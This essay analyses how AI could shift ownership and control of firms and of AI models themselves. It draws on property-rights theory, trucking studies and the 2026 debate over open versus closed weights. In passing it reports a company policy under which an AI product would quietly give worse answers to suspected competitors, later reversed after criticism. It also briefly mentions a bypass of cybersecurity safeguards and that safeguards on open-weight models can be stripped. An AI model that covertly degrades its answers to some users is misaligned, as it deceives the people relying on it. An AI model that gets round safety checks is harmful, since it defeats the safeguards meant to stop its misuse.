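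Such facts are hard to send to a central planning board. They change every day, and the board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Because a decision may depend on those differences, Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave it to the "man on the spot".

That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and tens of thousands of users economise, though hardly any of them know why.

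Software now records every sale at the till, so a retailer's head office no longer has to rely on averages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's analysts may know more than a local shopkeeper about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. But sales records don't show what customers looked for and couldn't find.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek as saying that people's unique information is useful only if the decisions that depend on it "are left to" them, but they leave out the words that follow, "or are made with his active coöperation". The omission matters for ownership because a company can get its employees' cooperation by paying them, without making them owners. Hayek's essay explains why a government can't plan a whole economy, but that doesn't settle whether someone with local knowledge, such as a café manager, should own the business.

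Later economists applied the argument inside firms. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) recounts, Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that firms should give decisions to the people whose knowledge is costly to transfer, though this makes those people harder to control. In their workshop slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the key principle of organisational design is to put knowledge and decisions together. Until recently, a firm usually had to do this by giving the decision to whoever had the knowledge, but AI may let it move the knowledge to the decision-maker instead.

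### Who should own the yacht

In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed a theory of what changes when an asset passes from one person to another. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended it to firms with many assets and employees. The theory treats ownership as residual control rights. When something comes up that no contract covers, the parties have to bargain, and the owner of an asset can stop the others from using it. People who expect to do badly in that bargaining put less effort into the business beforehand.

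Hart and Moore's example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one very rich customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a style of cooking that is worth 240 to the customer and useless anywhere else. They can't agree on a price in advance, so the chef will later have to split the 240 equally with everyone whose consent the chef needs.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the customer. The chef's share is 80, less than the cost of learning, so the chef doesn't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's consent, because another skipper is easy to hire. The chef's share is then 120, which makes learning worthwhile. The chef would also get 120 by owning the yacht.

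Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100 to learn the history of the islands and plan a better route, which would add another 240. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would get only 80 of this and wouldn't do it. The customer is now the best owner, because both employees would have enough reason to make the effort if the customer owned the yacht.

In general, an asset should belong to the person whose effort matters most among the effort that contracts don't cover, or to someone the others can't do without. Giving it to one person always has a drawback, because it weakens everyone else's bargaining position. Assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. If a boat's chef owned the galley and its skipper owned the hull, each could withhold their part to demand better terms, and splitting the ownership would bring no benefit.

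Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who both later won Nobel prizes, seriously criticised the theory. As VoxEU explains, they showed in 1999 that the parties to a contract don't have to foresee every event. They can agree in advance how to divide whatever the relationship turns out to be worth, if some procedure gets them to reveal its value honestly. Hart and Moore later accepted that their theory had weak foundations and overstated the importance of uncontracted investments. The theory may still predict who owns what, and those predictions can be tested.

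### The model of the café chain

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply the theory to a head office and two café managers. Each manager can put effort into something no contract specifies, such as mastering a cuisine popular in the neighbourhood. Either the managers own their cafés or head office owns both.

Two numbers describe the business. The gain from coordination, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when head office directs both cafés together instead of only one. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing, and if it is 1.5, the effort is worth 50% more. The second, α, is the fraction of the effort's value that a manager could get from the café without head office. It runs from 0, for a manager who can achieve nothing alone, to 1.

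The model divides the income by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each person the average of what their arrival adds across all the orders in which the three could join the business. In half of these orders, a given manager arrives before head office and adds only what that manager could earn alone. In a sixth, the manager arrives after head office but before the other manager, and in a third, the manager arrives last.

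Suppose a piece of extra effort is worth $100 when one manager works with head office and one café. The value in the complete group is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains of the manager's reward is

manager owns the café: (1/6 × $100) + (1/2 × α × $100)

head office owns both cafés: 1/6 × λ × $100

If α is 0.2, the manager who owns the café gets $16.67 + $10, or $26.67. The manager who works for head office gets the same amount when λ is 1.6. Setting the two lines equal for any α gives the general condition: central ownership does better if

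λ > 1 + 3α

Above that threshold, the managers have more reason to make an effort under central ownership. Head office has more reason to at any value of λ, because owning the cafés strengthens its position. Passing the threshold is therefore enough to make central ownership better, but it isn't necessary. If λ were 1.4 in this example, the managers would try less hard under central ownership and head office would try harder. Either effect could be larger, so a business below the threshold isn't necessarily better off with local owners.

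All this assumes that a café can run without its manager's knowledge. If the manager can't pass that knowledge on, the café is worthless to head office without the manager, and owning it gives head office no extra incentive. Local ownership then always does better in the model, as Hayek's argument would suggest.

AI can change this by making the knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records, learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts or eye movements, and find patterns in the data that no one had noticed. Once head office can hold both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

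Head office also has to be able to use what it learns. Suppose there are N cafés with identical managers, and head office can process information about only K of them. Central ownership is then sure to do better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as K rises:

| Cafés head office can process | Threshold for λ in the model | Threshold if the other cafés keep their ordinary value |
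|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The threshold is so high at K = 2 because the model assumes that if head office owns a café but can't process it, the manager's effort counts for nothing when the two bargain. In practice, such a branch would still sell coffee, so the last column gives the result if it is worth as much as it would be without coordination. More processing power still favours central ownership, but the change is much less dramatic.

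Nobody has measured λ or α for a real café chain. The model shows which changes would favour central ownership, but not how far AI has already brought them about.

### Evidence from shops

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs that all three were happening in retailing long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan and "not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each store would stock.

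Small retailers lost market share over the same decades. Firms with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Studies of other industries also find that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff.

Mrs. Fields is good evidence that computers can move decisions to head office. It is weaker evidence about ownership, the subject of the model, because a manager can follow a computer's instructions whoever owns the shop. A franchisee, for example, usually owns the business but has to follow the chain's manual.

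The retail figures do concern ownership, but cheap imports, motorways and bulk buying also helped large chains. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economic historian Frey (2025) cites research that attributes rising concentration in American industry more to lobbying by established firms than to unavoidable economies of scale. If that is right, some of the concentration would have happened without better computers.

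### What could keep decisions local

Some knowledge may never reach head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention the ability to read a face or a tone of voice, and rare situations with little data. They expect AI to take over more of this in time. But workers must also be willing to share what they know, and a café manager who expects head office to copy every useful discovery has less reason to make any.

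*Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how within organisations through AI agents, examines this problem. Colleagues can consult a central store when the expert is asleep or away, but employees have to put effort into contributing, and whether they do depends partly on trust. *Hivemind* cites a study in which monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing, while monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect. It proposes a federated system instead of a single store. So far there is only a prototype, and no one has measured whether people would share more with it.

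Distance can also keep decisions local, because signals take time to travel. A trading program may have to react within thousandths of a second, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Delays like these rarely matter to a business such as a café, so they are a reason for local control only in special cases.

Law could set broader limits on centralisation. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a doctor or a pilot to make certain decisions. People may also insist on a human judge even if software would be more consistent. A government that wanted the efficiency of central control could remove these limits.

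Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also make head office's expertise transferable to the branches, though they think central ownership will still prevail where coordination matters a great deal. They may underrate this possibility. With good AI, an independent café could negotiate with suppliers, plan its staffing and keep its accounts about as well as a chain does. In the model, this would mean a higher α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. AI could therefore raise both λ and α, and the model doesn't predict which will rise faster.

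Frey makes a broader case for local decisions, arguing that central organisations are good at applying existing technology but bad at finding out what to do next. Soviet planners could manage standardised production but couldn't cope with the uncertainty of the computer age. Japan's closely coordinated firms made their car workers 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, then lost ground when software became more important than hardware.

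Countries differ in too many ways for these cases to prove much about a company with AI. One of Frey's examples is also out of date. To show the limits of larger language models, he pointed to their score of about 5% on ARC, a reasoning test. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on a harder version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. This doesn't affect his historical point, which is about how many people are free to try something their superiors think won't work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves accept that local decisions may do better in periods of turbulence and innovation. The years in which AI spreads through the economy could easily be such a period.

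### Trucks and their drivers

American trucking is a better test than retailing because researchers can compare trucks that got a new information technology with similar trucks that didn't. Some long-distance drivers own their trucks, and others drive company trucks.

Drivers who own their trucks have a reason to look after them. A company driver may prefer to go fast and then take a long break, which wears out the engine even though the load arrives on time. But a company's dispatcher often finds a load for the return journey only when the truck is already far from home, and an owner can turn that load down or hold out for something better.

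On-board computers began to spread in the late 1980s. The simplest, called trip recorders, cost about $500 in 1992 and logged speed, braking and how the engine was running. Trucking companies could use them to check how carefully drivers drove, so they no longer needed drivers to own their trucks. If Grossman, Hart and Moore are right, companies should then own more of the trucks.

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested this with government surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had a computer, and 35,204 in 1992.

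| Usual distance from base | Driver-owned, 1987 | Driver-owned, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Driver ownership fell most, in percentage points, on long journeys, where drivers have the most scope to speed and where companies installed the most computers. But computers don't explain the whole decline, because driver ownership also fell by almost half on the shortest routes, where only about 7% of company drivers had a computer in 1992.

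To separate the effect of the computers, Baker and Hubbard sorted trucks into narrow groups, such as those based in California that carried food long distances in refrigerated trailers. Driver ownership fell more in groups that adopted more computers. In their main estimate, a rise in adoption from zero to 20% reduced the driver-owned share by 8% overall and by 15% on long hauls. These are relative reductions, so an 8% fall from a share of 14.6% is just over one percentage point.

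Companies might have installed computers on routes where driver ownership was already going to decline. To allow for this, Baker and Hubbard made a second estimate using only the differences in adoption that came from the type of cargo. Computers have other uses for some goods, such as proving to an insurer that a petrol tanker was driven safely. The second estimate was twice the first. They conclude that computers explain between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership.

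Baker and Hubbard's results depend somewhat on the method. A simpler calculation that includes every group shows almost no effect. They explain that nearly half the groups had no driver-owned trucks in either year, so the share couldn't fall any further. That is a fair explanation, but the main estimate uses only 426 of the 3,676 groups.

Fuel use supports their explanation. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders went further on a gallon, and the improvement was at least 0.16 miles per gallon greater for company drivers than for drivers who owned their trucks. Owners already had a reason to drive well, so monitoring should have changed their behaviour less.

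### The same computers pulling the other way

Firms with goods to move, called shippers, also have to choose between owning trucks and hiring a carrier that serves many customers. Baker and Hubbard studied this choice in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, using surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997. By 1997, 34% of the trucks had an on-board computer.

More advanced computers, which cost $3,000 to $4,000 in 1992, did everything a trip recorder did and also reported the truck's position and carried messages. A dispatcher who knew where a truck was could find it another load before it arrived, which helped to solve the problem of Hayek's half-empty steamers. In separate work, Hubbard found that by 1997 trucks with these computers drove 13% more miles with a load.

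The two abilities had opposite effects on ownership. Monitoring encouraged shippers to keep their own fleets, because it let them give drivers complicated jobs, such as delivering food and helping to unload it, and check how the drivers divided their time. Where drivers handled no cargo, monitoring had no measurable effect on whether shippers kept their own fleets. Tracking and messaging encouraged shippers to hire carriers, which have many customers and so gain more from matching trucks to loads.

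In groups where trip recorders spread to an additional 20% of the trucks, the share belonging to shippers rose by about 2 percentage points more than elsewhere. Replacing trip recorders with advanced computers on 20% of trucks shifted about 3 points from shippers to hired carriers. An advanced computer does both jobs, so fitting one to 20% of trucks that had neither device would have shifted only about 1 point to carriers. These shifts are small, but even the deregulation of trucking had changed the overall split by no more than 2 points. When Baker and Hubbard tried to allow for other causes of adoption, as they had in the study of drivers, the estimates became too imprecise to separate the two effects.

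Baker and Hubbard say that information technology has led to both larger and smaller firms in trucking. They think better coordination helps markets more than firms, because markets are good at coordinating scattered knowledge. This challenges Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's assumption that better information processing helps head office.

Still, the carriers that gained owned fleets and served many customers, so they were hardly small independents like the driver with one truck. The advanced computers shifted truck ownership away from drivers in one study and away from shippers in the other. Shippers gave up their own trucks and bought the service from specialists that could keep trucks busy.

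The studies of trucking support property rights theory more than they support the prediction about AI. Companies took over drivers' trucks because they could monitor how the drivers behaved, rather than because a computer had captured the drivers' knowledge. AI can monitor workers, capture their knowledge and coordinate their work. Its effect on ownership may therefore differ between industries, depending on whether monitoring, knowledge or coordination was previously the main obstacle to central ownership.

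### Owning the café and owning the AI

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about who will own cafés and trucks once powerful AI exists, and it doesn't settle who will own the AI. A chain could use an open-weight model on its own computers to make every decision its managers now make. Control within the chain would then be highly centralised, while ownership of AI systems across the economy could be spread among thousands of such firms. Conversely, thousands of independent cafés could subscribe to the same AI service. If that service chose their suppliers, planned their menus and suggested their prices, its provider would do much of the work of a head office without owning any of the cafés.

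The theory can be applied to the AI itself, with mixed results. It implies that fear of being locked in to one provider can stop a firm from investing. Suppose a chain could gain $180,000 by spending $100,000 to fit a model to its recipes, suppliers and staff. If the provider controls the adapted model and can later bargain for half the gain, the chain would get $90,000, which is less than it would spend, so it doesn't invest. If the chain owns a copy of the weights, it keeps the full $180,000.

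The developer also invests, and far more. If customers own copies they can use for ever without further payment, the developer has less reason to train the next model. Whose effort matters more will probably depend on the use. A general assistant owes nearly all its value to its developer, whereas a model that runs a factory may owe much of its value to years of adjustment by the factory's engineers.

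Weights also differ from yachts in that people can copy them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each asset has exactly one owner, as Hart and Moore's yacht does. A developer that gives a customer a copy keeps the original and can go on improving it. But it loses the power to exclude that customer, which is what Hart and Moore mean by ownership, so it can no longer charge for each use.

Their rule about assets that are useless without each other is relevant to the records an AI system builds up. An agent that has learned how a café works is of little use without its memory, and the memory may be of little use to a different agent. The rule implies that the same party should own both, but that party could be the provider or the café. If the provider owns both, a café that leaves may have to teach its next agent everything again, whereas a café that owns both can change providers and keep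 what its staff have taught the agent.

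## Whether concentration or spread is the greater danger

A café can own the model that plans its menus and staffing only if a developer has published one, and governments could prevent publication. Safety and political concerns could therefore determine who owns AI, regardless of which form of ownership is cheaper. A government that thought capable models too dangerous to publish could confine new ones to a few supervised data centres, even if home computers could run them cheaply. A government that thought a few companies had grown too powerful could pay for open models, even if central services cost less.

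Supporters of restriction worry mostly that outsiders might misuse a very capable model, while their opponents worry about misuse by its owner or by a government with power over the owner.

### Weights that nobody can recall

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from only months earlier, had never managed it. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so they might do much worse against a well-guarded company.

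Four days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Those safeguards depend on the companies running the models themselves. If the companies had published the weights, other people could have used the same models on the same problems.

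A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close a customer's account. The American security think tank CNAS (2024) pointed out that a developer can't monitor an open model on someone else's hardware. The hardware's owner can also remove the model's safeguards with little effort, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, and nobody can recall the weights after release. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

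A company that keeps a model's weights can still cut off access to it, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic called the problem narrow, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). No government could have brought about such a shutdown if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June,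 according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Companies that decide who may work at the frontier

People who fear concentration can cite the same 18 days. Customers worldwide lost their best tools overnight because of a dispute between one company and one government. Later that month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Restrictions like these also encourage people to look for models that nobody can switch off, and in July AFP's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026) reported that this was already happening.

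Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from July 2026, he argues that attempts to prevent this are creating another danger. A handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier and what they may research. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the universities whose research made such models possible mostly can't get access to them.

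Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy under which a product could quietly give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. It bothers Konwinski that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". In terms of property rights theory, Anthropic did have the right to make it, at least where no law or contract ruled it out. Konwinski's real objection is that so few organisations hold such rights over a technology that so many other people depend on for their work.

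He also thinks concentration makes AI less safe. "Safety is error correction", he writes, and medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If only the employees of a few companies can study the best models, fewer people will notice their flaws. A supporter of restriction could reply that learning from mistakes works only if people survive the first one and can undo the damage. Nobody can withdraw a published model the way an airline can ground a faulty type of aircraft after a crash.

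Konwinski would accept some limits on openness, however. He proposes a research commons, paid for by governments, charities and companies, where scientists from many institutions could work with frontier-scale computing. It wouldn't have to publish its most dangerous models, so a supporter of restriction could accept it. But it would do little for distributed ownership, because households and cafés would still buy AI from somebody else. Konwinski also concedes that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, which would probably stay ahead.

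### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put concentration and misuse on the same scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons over several rounds and can change their minds after seeing what others have said. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest, and the repeated rounds help clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a question.

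The study took place in three rounds in late 2025, with 272 experts and 24 risks. For the risks they knew about, the experts estimated how likely each level of harm was by late 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and again on the assumption that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

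| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth of 24, only 0.02 points behind the top three. Its estimate of 18% has a 95% interval of 12.1% to 24.8%, which overlaps with the interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%. The study therefore doesn't establish which danger is greater, but it is evidence against treating concentration as a minor side effect of keeping people safe.

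The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, though only 26.8% of the experts picked them, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%.

One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are in the best position to profit from it. The estimates support this only weakly. In them, new measures cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about 39%, compared with 43% for weapons and cyberattacks.

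These are experts' beliefs, and they depend heavily on the study's definitions. The study defined power centralisation to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking more of inequality than of political control. It also counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, alongside a million deaths, though the stock market can lose more than $100 billion in a bad week. The experts answered before the cyber results of 2026 and might have rated misuse higher if they had seen them.

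### Whether spread protects anyone

Many people who favour open models, including Barak, hope that if everyone has powerful AI, nobody can use it to dominate the rest. Whether wide access also protects people from attack depends on how well they can defend themselves. Suppose each person with unsupervised access to a very capable model has a probability p of attempting a disastrous attack in a given year. If n people have access and defences stop a fraction d of the attempts, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

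1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))ⁿ

With an invented p of one in a million, this gives:

| People with access | No defences | Defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

When attack is easy, the danger comes from the worst person with access, even if nearly everyone else is decent. For ten million unsupervised owners to pose no more danger than a thousand users facing no defences, defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

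A closed model doesn't automatically belong in the top row, though, because a popular service can have far more users than any open-weight model. The provider of a closed model can refuse a request or report a customer, an extra defence that disappears when people run the model at home. If the provider monitors badly, or thieves copy the weights, central ownership protects people much less.

Defence is easier in some fields than others. A software company can use a capable model to find and fix flaws in its own programs, and send the fixes to every customer within days. Wide access helps here because the people who know a program best can search it themselves. A new disease is much harder to defend against, since researchers may need months to develop a vaccine and millions of people then have to take it. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger for a model that is good at finding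 software flaws than for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, though a general-purpose model may be able to do both.

Even in cybersecurity, defenders need time to act. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Delaying wider release lets trusted defenders use a new model first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release for open-weight models, in which developers widen access in stages, combined with technical safeguards and preparation by the rest of society. The lag between closed and open-weight models already provides an unplanned delay, but it does little to protect a hospital with old software that nobody updates.

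Distributed ownership is also only a partial defence against powerful owners, because it limits their power to exclude people more than their power to get ahead of them. A firm with its own copy of a good model can keep working when a provider cuts it off, so threats to cut it off are less effective. But a company with a better model and millions of chips can still outcompete that firm, or find flaws in its systems that the firm's older model misses.

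### Whether a few companies are easier to inspect

Advanced AI is easier to inspect if five companies hold it than if it is spread across ten million homes. The experts in the Delphi study gave most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, action by the firms and people who use a model would come too late or be too small in scale. They also warn that developers have a motive to cut corners, since a company that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. Mandatory standards and liability counter that motive in aviation and medicine, but hardly any such rules exist yet for AI.

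The United States has begun to inspect new models under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The scheme is voluntary on paper, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers submit a model for a 30-day review before release, during which only some of their own employees may use it. The rules don't clearly define which abilities or national security risks bring a model into the scheme. The White House decided not to publish the rules, and they were still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

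Secret review rules can help the big companies under inspection, because a start-up can't prepare for a review whose terms it doesn't know. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big firms have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The rules also give the government a great deal of power over the companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". A firm that needs the administration's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request unrelated to safety. June's directive also had a doubtful legal basis. An essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog questions whether the Commerce Department can treat access to a hosted model as an export.

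Having few companies to inspect therefore helps any government, whatever its intentions. An honest regulator can quickly check every frontier model, and a president who wanted to silence critics would have only a few executives to threaten. Inspection reduces the danger of concentration only if someone can also oversee the inspector. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes applying the constitutional separation of powers to AI, so that no single institution controls it. This could mean published rules, a regulator that doesn't answer directly to the president, and a right of appeal to the courts.

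The European Union comes closer to this, because its powers rest on a published law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with $100 billion in turnover could probably afford the maximum fine of $3 billion, so the threat of losing European customers may matter more. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that the EU's law concentrates on how people use AI systems and pays too little attention to who controls the models and data centres behind them, so a company could follow every rule and still grow more powerful.

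### Limits on owning and duties on operating

Rules on the use of AI can apply under either central or distributed ownership, just as a speed limit applies to every driver and leaves people free to own a car. For example, a law could make a company responsible when its software unfairly rejects a job applicant, whether the software runs on the company's own machine or a provider's. A ban on publishing model weights, or on keeping a copy of them, would impose central ownership.

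No major government had imposed a general ban of that kind by early December 2026. The American review scheme, as Axios described it on 4 August, covers only closed models and explicitly doesn't restrict open ones after their release. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing. If only closed models face a 30-day delay, developers can avoid it by publishing their weights, which would be at odds with the scheme's purpose of controlling dangerous abilities.

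American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models mostly concern who may use them. As of mid-October there was no blanket ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, support for American open models, and technical measures against copying. A procurement ban stops public bodies from buying a model, but private businesses can still run it.

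China's proposals bear more directly on ownership. On 16 October its government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover Chinese firms that deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but would exempt access through websites, apps and similar online services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign company could therefore subscribe to a restricted Chinese model more easily than it could get a copy to run itself. The draft would simplify licensing for open-weight releases and exempt technology that is already public. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration for open releases within a week. But Beijing could use the registration process to refuse later models.

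Governments also have reasons to keep open weights available. The June shutdown showed every country outside the United States what dependence on an American service can mean. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that relying on Chinese open-weight models would only replace one dependency with another. The second dependency is milder, though, because China could stop supplying new models but couldn't withdraw those already released.

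American companies are also lobbying for openness. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open-weight models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs (Dille, 2026). Microsoft also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, because it rents out the computers on which many customers would run them.

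In the United States, a ban on publishing weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

Congress was considering several duties on companies. One bipartisan House draft relies on private auditors to examine models after training and gives no agency a veto over their release, according to *A view from DC*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, on Representative Ted Lieu's website, describes another bill that would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

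A legal duty can limit who owns AI without mentioning ownership, depending on who has to carry it out. If the law required whoever runs an AI system to be able to shut it down, a café running one could comply by unplugging its computer. If the law instead required the developer to be able to shut down every copy, no developer could legally publish a model's weights, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

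## How far past technologies can guide the forecast

Law is only one of the things that determined who owned earlier machines. The histories of electricity, computing and cars suggest six factors to check for AI:

- economies of scale: whether big machines, or many machines run together, do the work more cheaply
- price of the smallest useful unit: the cost of the cheapest machine that does the job
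- hours of use: how long one owner keeps the machine busy
- skill: how much an owner has to know, or pay someone else to know
- dependence on a network: whether the machine needs wires, tracks or services that someone else controls
- legal permission: whether a law, contract or patent stops people from owning the machine

Each factor can push ownership towards a few central suppliers or towards many private owners. The AI column below covers the choice a household or small firm faces between a subscription and a machine of its own.

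| Factor | Factory electricity, 1910 | Office computing, 1984 | Cars, 1923 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Central: larger turbines burned less coal per unit | Distributed: a dollar bought as much computing on a small machine | Distributed: building cars in bulk saved money, but running them in fleets saved little | Central: users share the cost of training, and batching gets more work from each chip |
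| Smallest useful unit | Mixed: a factory could afford a generator, but a small shop could not | Distributed: a few thousand dollars | Distributed: $298 for a Model T | Mixed: about $5,000 for a good small model, several times that for the largest open-weight ones |
| Hours of use | Central: most customers needed power for part of the day | Central, but weakly: machines sat idle, but they were cheap | Central, but weakly: cars sat idle, but they were cheap | Mixed: central for occasional questions, distributed for agents that work for hours |
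| Skill | Central: a private plant needed staff to run it | Distributed: office workers could learn to use a spreadsheet | Distributed: owners drove, and garages did repairs | Central: owners handle security and have to judge what a small model can do |
| Network | Distributed: a private generator needed no outside wires | Distributed: a personal computer worked without a telephone line | Distributed: anyone could drive on public roads | Mixed: a model runs offline, but an agent needs other companies' websites |
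| Legal permission | Mostly distributed: factories could generate power, though General Electric had agreed not to supply Insull's local rivals | Distributed: nobody needed a licence | Distributed: the Selden patent no longer stood in the way | Distributed: no major government has a general ban on publishing or keeping weights |
| Outcome | Central within ten years | Distributed | Distributed | Unknown |

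On these entries, AI in 2026 looks more like factory electricity in 1910 than like the personal computer or the car. That is weak evidence, because three cases are too few to tell which factors matter. Economies of scale and skill both match the outcome in all three. Even if none of the six factors had any influence, and each pointed to central or distributed ownership at random with equal odds in each case, the chance that at least one would match all three outcomes would be 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55%. Cases that weren't used to choose the factors are a better test.

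### Telephone sets

For much of the twentieth century, Americans couldn't own the telephones in their homes. Until 1968, the telephone company had to supply all the equipment (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1982). AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned customers from attaching any device the company hadn't supplied. If a customer attached one, the company could remove it or cut off the service.

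Everything except the law and the need for a network favoured customers owning their telephones. A telephone was cheap and easy to use, and AT&T could have gained almost as much by selling millions of them as it did by owning them.

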